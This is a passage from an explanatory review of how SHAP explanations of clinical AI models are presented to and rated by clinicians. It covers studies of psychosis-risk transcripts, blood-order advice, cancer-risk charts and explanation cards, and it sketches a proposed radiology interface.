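The SHAP values therefore apply to Mistral's words, not the patient's. If a patient said "I keep going over it" and Mistral wrote "frequent rumination", the system could highlight "rumination". One clinician commented that it was unclear whether the system had received the full transcript or only the summary.

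All three versions of the classifier were right more than 90% of the time, but a program that always answered "high risk" would have been right 83.6% of the time, because that share of the transcripts came from high-risk people. The first two steps helped. For one version, they raised the share of healthy people it recognised from 40% to 81%, while the share of high-risk people it recognised fell only from 96% to 93%.

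Two of the displays were standard ones, a bar chart of the most influential words and a text with coloured tokens. Fong and colleagues then worked with clinicians on formats that group the values:

- A *symptom chart* has one bar for each symptom area, showing the average SHAP value in that area.
- A *sentence summary* shows the sentence with the highest average value in favour of "high risk".
- A *narrative* is a short paragraph by another language model, Qwen3-4B, with a quotation from the patient.

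Averaging SHAP values over words can change which evidence a clinician sees. Suppose the values in a 20-word sentence add up to 0.40, and those in a 5-word sentence add up to 0.15. If the system averages over words, the sentences score 0.02 and 0.03, so it picks the shorter one even though the longer one raised the output more. Evidence for and against "high risk" can also cancel out within a symptom area, and the sentence summary leaves out the evidence against "high risk".

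Twenty-eight psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants rated how interpretable each format was, from 1 to 5.

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 |
| Highlighted tokens | 2.50 |
| Symptom chart | 3.71 |
| Narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives, for different symptoms | 4.21 |
| Sentence summary | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with a narrative | 4.32 |

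All four formats with sentences were rated significantly higher than the bar chart of words and the highlighted tokens, but their ratings did not differ significantly from one another. The study therefore gives no good reason to prefer a chart with a narrative (rated 4.32) to a single extracted sentence (rated 4.25).

It also doesn't show that prose was the main reason for the improvement. The symptom chart, which has no sentences, scored 1.53 points higher than the bar chart of words, about 70% of the difference between the worst and best formats. Clinicians may have disliked the standard displays mostly because isolated words mean little to them, whereas they already assess "suspiciousness".

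Five people also rated how well the formats matched clinical reasoning and intuition. The results were similar, but five raters are too few to add much evidence.

The ratings came from a ten-minute questionnaire. Its introduction described the system as "very exciting" and more than 90% accurate, which may have raised the ratings overall but wouldn't explain why people preferred some formats to others. Participants made no diagnoses, so the study couldn't test whether any format improved accuracy or helped clinicians notice the classifier's mistakes.

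### When a language model writes the explanation

A CHiRPE narrative describes the patient, though a clinician could easily take it for the classifier's reasons. The published instructions ask Qwen3-4B to rewrite an interview excerpt as a paragraph describing a symptom, but don't ask it to explain the prediction. SHAP affects which part of the interview the narrative covers.

Suppose the classifier reacted to the word "constantly" in a passage about guilt, perhaps because Mistral used it more often in summaries of high-risk patients. The highlighted tokens would reveal this odd dependence. A narrative about persistent guilt would be easier to interpret but less faithful, because it would sound clinically sensible and hide the classifier's dependence on that word.

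The narratives can also misstate what the patient said. Using an automatic check, Fong and colleagues found contradictions in 6.76% of the narratives' statements, or about one in 15. The check compares one text with another, so it can't detect a narrative that describes the patient correctly but misrepresents why the classifier reached its answer.

An explanation that a language model writes on its own may have little in common with SHAP. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) gives results for 14 intensive care patients. The average agreement between the explanations and the prediction model's top SHAP features was only 0.171, and half of the explanations mentioned none of those features. Yet 13 of the 14 supported the risk label that the model had predicted, so a doctor would have had trouble noticing that their reasons differed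 from SHAP's.

A system can keep the text much closer to the SHAP values. In *NEURON*, the features in the written explanations covered about 94% of the SHAP credit. The explanations scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect people's needs, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP values alone. But mentioning the right features is only part of being faithful, because a sentence can name the right blood test and still give the wrong reason why it mattered.

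Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, ran into this problem while building software that sends SHAP values and charts to ChatGPT. In early trials, ChatGPT sometimes confused the base value with the patient's prediction, so they added definitions to its instructions. Even in their published example, ChatGPT's explanation of a liver disease prediction suggests that a high enzyme level is "possibly due to alcohol use". This is medically reasonable, but it didn't come from the prediction model, which used blood tests and demographic data and had no direct information about drinking.

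Their test with users was very small. Five laypeople and two doctors rated how understandable the explanations were, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Display | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| SHAP chart with general text | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| SHAP chart with text adapted to the model and reader | 3.28 | 4.20 |

The doctors already found the charts fairly clear and wanted any text to be short. But *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life in ALS* concludes that clinicians may not understand SHAP values well enough without a verbal explanation.

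### Blood orders before surgery

In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how clinicians used a model's advice and what they thought of it. The model estimated how many units of red blood cells a patient would need for chest surgery, so that the hospital could have enough blood ready. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations.

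Each clinician used three displays, with six written patient cases for each:

- the model's result alone;
- the result with a SHAP chart of the three most influential features;
- the result with the SHAP chart and a clinical explanation.

The third display kept the SHAP chart and added text, and no display had text alone. The study therefore can't show whether sentences could replace the chart, or whether clinicians still used the chart once they had the text.

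For each case, participants made a decision, received the advice, and could then change their decision. The researchers measured acceptance as the *weight of advice*:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final order} - \text{first order}}{\text{model's recommendation} - \text{first order}}$$

If a surgeon first orders 2 units, the model recommends 6, and the surgeon changes the order to 4, the weight of advice is 2/4, or 0.5. The value is 0 if the surgeon ignores the advice and 1 if the surgeon adopts it completely.

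| Clinicians | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Across all 63 clinicians, average acceptance was about 0.5 with the result alone, 0.6 with the SHAP chart, and just over 0.7 when text was added to the chart. Acceptance changed most among senior doctors. The differences were not statistically significant among fellows, but there were few fellows.

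Averages for clinicians in surgical departments changed much less, from 0.48 to 0.50 and then to 0.58, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.67). In emergency departments, the averages rose from 0.43 to 0.69 and then to 0.83. Surgeons may have had firmer views about how much blood an operation needs, though the groups were too small to be sure. A hospital that introduces such a tool for its surgeons may not see the same effect as in the overall result.

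Opinions followed the same order. The average usability score, out of 100, was 60.3 for the result alone, 68.5 with SHAP and 72.7 with the clinical explanation. Trust and satisfaction rose too. Participants didn't find the fuller displays any more complex or cumbersome, though they saw only a few cases.

None of this shows that the orders improved. The table applies rounded averages from the study to an invented case in which a surgeon first orders 2 units and the model recommends 6.

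| Display | Weight of advice | Final order | Error if the patient needs 6 | Error if the patient needs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result alone | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 too few | 2.0 too many |
| With SHAP | 0.6 | 4.4 | 1.6 too few | 2.4 too many |
| With SHAP and clinical explanation | 0.7 | 4.8 | 1.2 too few | 2.8 too many |

Hur and colleagues compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which measures whether the surgeon was right to follow the model. A more persuasive display improves the surgeon's order when the model is right. But as in the chest X-ray trial in the previous section, greater acceptance can mean more errors when the advice is wrong.

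To find out whether the orders improved, a study would need to include wrong recommendations and compare the final orders with what the patients needed.

### Cancer risk in charts and sentences

People who prefer a sentence to a SHAP chart may like the words or the method used to produce the explanation. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. They used QCancer, which British family doctors can use to estimate a patient's risk of cancer, and wrote descriptions of fictitious patients with possible stomach or gullet cancer.

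They compared SHAP with *occlusion*, which changes one feature to a reference value and measures how far the prediction moves. This is the simple deletion test from the first section. The reference was a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex. Participants saw one of these pairs:

- a SHAP chart and an occlusion chart;
- a SHAP chart and occlusion text.

One invented patient was a 65-year-old woman who smoked heavily, had indigestion, had lost her appetite and found it hard to swallow. QCancer calculated her risk as 31.9%. The occlusion text stated that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%", because without it her risk would have been 1.1%. Her age raised the risk by 28.7 points, indigestion by 22.1, smoking by 17.7 and loss of appetite by 11.3, while her weight lowered it by 2.2.

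Each of these numbers is correct by itself, but they add up to about 108 points, more than three times her total risk, because the deletion test counts joint effects more than once. Occlusion is easier to put into words than SHAP, but readers will be badly misled if they take its percentages as shares of the risk.

The study included no SHAP text because the researchers could not find a way to write it that was both accurate and easy to understand. Ninety-four members of the public and 69 medical students rated how well they understood the explanations on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives the estimated advantage of the second display over the first.

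| Comparison | What changes | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart and occlusion chart | method | +0.04 (p = 0.847) | +0.51 (p = 0.088) |
| Occlusion chart and occlusion text | format | +1.06 (p = 0.030) | −0.09 (p = 0.841) |
| SHAP chart and occlusion text | both | +0.80 (p = 0.001) | +0.67 (p = 0.008) |

Among the public, the two charts scored almost the same, so the advantage came from the text. Among the medical students, text had no advantage over a chart of the same numbers. If anything, they preferred the method that produced those numbers, although that difference could be due to chance. Rago and colleagues suggest that a liking for text may explain the overall result. That fits the public's results well, but the ratings from the medical students, who are the closer match for clinicians, give it little support.

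Trust followed a similar pattern. The public trusted occlusion text more than SHAP charts (p = 0.009), while the students trusted occlusion charts more than SHAP charts (p = 0.035) but showed no clear preference for the text.

Participants also had to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The estimated success rates were roughly as follows:

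| Participants | SHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 32% | 24% |
| Medical students | 24% | 39% |

Only the students' result for occlusion was reliably better than guessing, and neither group did significantly better with one method than the other. The test may have underestimated how well participants understood SHAP, because one of the answers marked wrong was the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature, which is close to how many people would explain a SHAP value.

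Yet most participants could use the displays to find the most important feature, with 72% of the public and 86% of the students naming it correctly in at least three of four cases. So people can read the order of the bars without knowing what their lengths mean, and still report that they understand the explanation fairly well.

### Opinions and performance

In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical software, published in leading journals and conferences after 2017. SHAP was the most common method, with 12 studies. The survey classifies clinicians' perceptions as positive in eight of those studies and neutral in four. Its main table has no column for whether clinicians' decisions improved.

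The survey's descriptions of the 12 studies don't include a comparison of clinicians' accuracy with and without SHAP. The study of blood orders and two others come closest to measuring behaviour or agreement. Jung and colleagues found that clinicians agreed more with a system after seeing explanations of its predictions, and Abraham and colleagues found that clinicians' own risk assessments largely agreed with a model's. The descriptions are short and the survey covers only some journals and conferences, so trials of accuracy with SHAP may exist, but they are clearly not the usual kind of test.

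The survey does include accuracy results for other methods. For example, Cabitza and colleagues gave 16 doctors heat maps for difficult spinal X-rays and reported better diagnoses. Such studies can be run with few participants, but small samples make the results imprecise. The median study in the survey had about 16 participants, and only nine of the 31 had at least 30.

Some of the 12 studies also help explain why clinicians may be unenthusiastic about SHAP. Users of a diabetes risk monitoring tool built by Bhattacharya and colleagues found SHAP too complex and preferred simple charts that compared patients, along with suggestions they could act on. In another diabetes study, by Kovalchuk and colleagues, clinicians found reasoning based on existing medical policies easier to understand than a model's prediction with SHAP. These preferences are as much about an explanation's content as about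 whether it uses words or pictures.

In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internists gave SHAP summary charts an average of 4.5 out of 5, and gave 4.2 to sentences such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". A difference of 0.3 among ten people is small, and the ratings also compare two kinds of information. The charts showed which features mattered across all patients, while the sentences described what might change one patient's risk.

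Clinicians often give high ratings in studies that offer little evidence of benefit. Eleven of 12 cardiologists in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* agreed that SHAP reports worded by a language model increased their trust, but the survey did not test whether they read heartbeats more accurately. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports average ratings of 3.60 to 4.60 from five clinicians, and rightly warns that these are not evidence of clinical benefit.

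*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that adding explanations to a model's predictions did not significantly affect healthcare workers' satisfaction, trust or understanding. Most of the workers already had a positive view of the prediction alone.

Clinicians' opinions of explanations may also be a poor guide to their behaviour. Nagendran and colleagues studied intensive care doctors deciding what to prescribe and found no correlation between how useful the doctors considered explanations and how much the explanations influenced them, according to Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025). Rago and colleagues add that feature attributions had no benefit over the prediction alone.

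Earlier research on QCancer came closer to measuring the quality of decisions by comparing them with clinical guidelines. Rago and colleagues describe an experiment in which family doctors received the tool's risk estimates without an explanation. The doctors became more or less inclined to refer the patient in 26% of cases and reversed their decision in 3%. The changed decisions were more consistent with the guidelines. When Pálfi and colleagues later added a chart of each feature's weight, the doctors neither trusted the tool more nor followed it more often.

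## How should a clinical interface present SHAP highlights?

Designers can prevent some misreadings of SHAP by changing the interface. The table pairs likely misreadings with possible remedies. A remedy is "tested" if clinicians or health students have used or rated something close to it, "proposed" if researchers or clinicians have recommended it, and "inferred" if it follows from how SHAP works.

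| Misreading | Remedy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Equally red patches on two patients' scans had equal effects | Use one colour scale for all patients | Inferred |
| A value of 0.4 always means 40 percentage points | Print the unit and the base value | Proposed |
| "Pneumothorax" in red means that the model missed the "no" | Highlight whole phrases | Partly tested: clinicians preferred larger groupings |
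| The most important feature overall is also the most important for this patient | Show only this patient's values | Tested with five people |
| Without a finding, the prediction would fall by exactly its SHAP value | Let the clinician hide the finding and run the model again | Proposed |
| A fluent paragraph gives the model's reasons | Label each text with its source | Proposed |
| A sensible-looking highlight means a correct prediction | Ask for the clinician's judgement first | Tested, with no clear gain in accuracy |

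The fourth row comes from *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026). Five people with health backgrounds, several of them students, explored a heart disease model through a dashboard and a chat assistant. The dashboard showed feature rankings for one patient and for all patients side by side. When participants used it to find the feature that contributed most to the patient's prediction, all five instead named the one that mattered most across all patients. With the chat assistant, which gave the patient's own SHAP values, four of the five answered correctly for a different patient. The sample is tiny, but leaving the overall ranking off a patient's screen has almost no downside.

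### Interviews with cardiovascular professionals

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and one internist in Germany. The subject was a prototype that uses seven blood values to estimate the risk that a patient's heart failure will soon worsen. After brief instructions, each participant examined three explanations of the same prediction for the same patient:

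- a SHAP bar chart of the blood values' contributions;
- *counterfactuals*, a table of three scenarios in which changes to the blood values would change the prediction;
- an *anchor*, a rule stating which blood values are enough for the model to predict a high risk. This one used only two.

| | SHAP chart | Counterfactuals | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank (1 is best) | 1.26 | 2.20 | 2.53 |
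| Participants who ranked it first | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Considered good for | quick overviews, routine follow-up | doubtful cases, teaching | quick cut-offs, non-specialists |
| Main complaints | unclear units, no normal ranges | slow to read, impractical changes | too simple, adds little |

Seven participants were initially unsure what the SHAP values meant, though a short explanation usually solved this. Six mistook the three counterfactual scenarios for measurements taken over time. One cardiologist worried that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might prompt an inappropriate transfusion. With counterfactuals, as with SHAP values, a change that lowers the model's estimate may not help the patient.

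Eight participants wanted a combination of explanations. One suggested showing the SHAP chart by default and the counterfactuals after a click. Haas and colleagues recommend this arrangement, with anchors also available on request.

These preferences seem to conflict with the studies in which clinicians rated sentences above SHAP charts. But participants here compared the chart with a dense table and a two-value rule, not with a plain-language explanation. They also knew the blood values well, whereas isolated words from a transcript mean little to a clinician. The interviews therefore support SHAP charts for laboratory data, but don't show that the charts are better than written explanations or that clinicians would like SHAP overlays on scans.

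The SHAP chart was also easy to accept. Two physicians had checked it for clinical plausibility beforehand, and ten participants said it matched their expectations. The study can't show how clinicians would react to a SHAP chart that contradicted their expectations.

In an earlier interview study, *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024), eleven Dutch clinicians also tended to prefer SHAP bars, in their case over counterfactuals and weighted rules. Some found the bars almost too simple to believe. Röber and colleagues warn that such simplicity can create a false sense of understanding, especially when the chart agrees with what the clinician already thinks. About half of the clinicians asked, unprompted, for background on the model, such as its training data. A designer could put this background behind a click, as with the counterfactuals.

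Training is another option. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), clinicians watched a video about SHAP bar charts and took a ten-question test before the main task. A hospital could do the same before giving staff access to a tool. This would take each person a few minutes but wouldn't slow down individual cases.

### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) proposes that developers add an *explanation card* to each explanation. The card contains the results of extra checks on the model and instructions for interpreting the explanation.

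One of their examples is for a doctor using a heart disease model. Suppose a 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22, while the value for a 53-year-old is zero. The doctor might draw three conclusions:

- Similar patients of about the same age have similar SHAP values.
- This patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53.
- In general, the predicted risk rises with age.

All three can be false. For example, suppose changing this patient's age from 43 to 53 raises the SHAP value for age by 0.22 but lowers the value for chest pain during exercise from 0.50 to 0.20. The model's output then falls by 0.08, even though a plot of the SHAP values for age slopes upwards. This can't happen in a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, but few complex models work that way.

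The worked card has the following parts:

- The patient's score is 0.565, with a note that the model classifies patients with positive scores as sick.
- The card describes a group of similar patients, based on the 50 closest matches. In the example, they are men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160, along with limits for the other features.
- Each feature has a plot with a red dot for the patient's SHAP value, blue dots for the similar patients and a blue trend line.
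- Two dotted lines mark the smallest and largest changes in the prediction when the feature varies.
- A sentence explains that the dots and trend line roughly reflect how the feature affects the prediction.

To draw the dotted lines for age, the software takes each similar patient, changes only the age and runs the model again. For patient $i$, this gives the curve

$$c_i(a) = f_i(a) - f_i(a_i) + \phi_i$$

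where $f_i(a)$ is the model's output with the patient's age set to $a$, $a_i$ is the patient's real age, and $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value for age. The curve therefore passes through the patient's own dot. At each age, the dotted lines mark the highest and lowest of all the curves.

In the invented example, the patient's curve starts at −0.22 and falls to −0.30 at age 53, where the SHAP dots are near zero. The lower dotted line must therefore be at −0.30 or below, far from the dots. When the gap is this wide, the doctor shouldn't use the plot to judge how age affects the prediction. Günther and colleagues include a real case like this, in which the SHAP values rise with age but the patient's predicted risk falls. The SHAP values are still correct shares of the predictions, but they don't show how the patient's predicted risk changes with age.

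The checks take extra computing time. Trying 20 ages for each of 50 patients takes 1,000 runs for one feature, or ten seconds if each run takes a hundredth of a second. The doctor also has to read a plot for every feature. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the SHAP card is fairly technical, and they have not yet tested it with users.

Even the worked card doesn't give the score's unit. If the score is in log-odds, as is usual for this type of model, 0.565 means a probability of about 64%, but a doctor could easily misread it as 56.5%.

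Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help developers meet the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for high-risk systems, which start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. But they designed the cards for tables of data. A scan has no single measurement, such as age, that the software can vary, so the closest equivalent is to hide part of the image and run the model again.

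### An example screen for a scan and a note

Suppose a hospital uses the pneumonia model from the first section, which reads an X-ray and a referral note. The proposed screen below combines remedies from the table, but their combined benefit is unknown.

The radiologist first sees the original X-ray and note without highlights and enters a provisional diagnosis. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes an interface that follows this order, using Grad-CAM. This order adds a step to every case, including the easy ones.

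The model's estimate then appears, with a switch for the SHAP overlay. In *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), radiographers wanted a switch or a separate image because an overlay could disturb their search for other problems. *Co-Annotator* (2026), a tool for retinal scans, lets clinicians turn an attention heat map on and off with a right-click. Turning on the overlay takes one click, but reading it takes longer. *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (2025) cites a study in which radiologists liked heat maps but took 33% longer to report.

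Full red means a contribution of at least 40 percentage points for every patient, both on the X-ray and in the note. This prevents the software from making a tiny effect look strong. The drawback is that a region that adds 2 points gets only 5% of the full colour and is practically invisible. The screen therefore also lists the numbers:

| Part of the estimate | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average for the reference patients | 10% |
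| Lung region A | +42 points |
| Lung region B | +17 points |
| "Fever" in the note | +12 points |
| **Estimate for this patient** | **80%** |

The first line gives the starting point for the additions and should also name the reference patients, for example "adults X-rayed for a cough", because a different group would change the contributions. The list takes a few seconds to read. It should explain the rounding, since the whole numbers add up to 81. Any laboratory values in the clinical note should have local units and normal ranges. One of Barbu and colleagues' participants pointed out that doctors in Estonia would have to convert the dashboard's cholesterol values.

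In the note, the software highlights whole phrases, so "no pneumothorax" is blue throughout instead of half blue and half red. This fits the study by Fong and colleagues, in which clinicians rated grouped SHAP values higher. Scattered highlights can also be a problem on images, as some pathologists found in *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020).

Grouping also saves computing time. With eight phrases and four lung regions, the software can calculate exact SHAP values in 4,096 model runs, or about 41 seconds, before the radiologist opens the case. However, someone has to define the groups, and a single value for a phrase doesn't show how its words interact.

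If the radiologist doubts the explanation, they can select lung region A and choose "hide and run again". The estimate falls from 80% to 25%. This 55-point drop is larger than the region's SHAP value of 42 points because the SHAP value also averages over cases where other evidence is missing. The screen has to label both numbers clearly, or the difference will look like an error. The extra run can also reveal redundant evidence that the overlay can't show, such as two shadows that are each enough for the prediction.

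All five participants in the study by Barbu and colleagues correctly answered a question about changing one feature, with both the dashboard and the chat assistant. Participants also suggested a reset button and clearer feedback when a change affects the prediction. For scans, the interface should show the altered image and repeat the test with the altered region filled in a different way. If the estimate is 25% with a blur but 60% with inpainting, the radiologist shouldn't rely on either number. The computation takes a fraction of a second, but the radiologist needs much longer to choose a region and compare the results, so the test makes sense only for doubtful cases.

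The last element is a short text, such as "Lung region A raised the estimate most, by 42 points. Automatic summary of SHAP values." It names a region but no finding, because SHAP doesn't identify findings. If the hospital adds a language model's description of the X-ray, that description needs a separate label to make clear that it isn't the pneumonia model's reasoning. One participant in Barbu and colleagues' study thought that Gemini, which ran the chat assistant, also made the heart disease predictions.

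Barbu and colleagues' software puts results into fixed templates and never sends them to the language model, so the language model can't change the numbers. The templated sentences are less flexible and add reading time, and even a correctly labelled sentence may make wrong advice more persuasive.

The summary, the list and the option to hide a region could stay closed until the radiologist asks for them. *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* describes another study in which radiologists preferred a combination of text, confidence scores and heat maps, but detected lung nodules and masses more accurately with text alone. But too many closed panels would be a nuisance. One of Barbu and colleagues' participants wrote that practitioners want as few clicks as possible.
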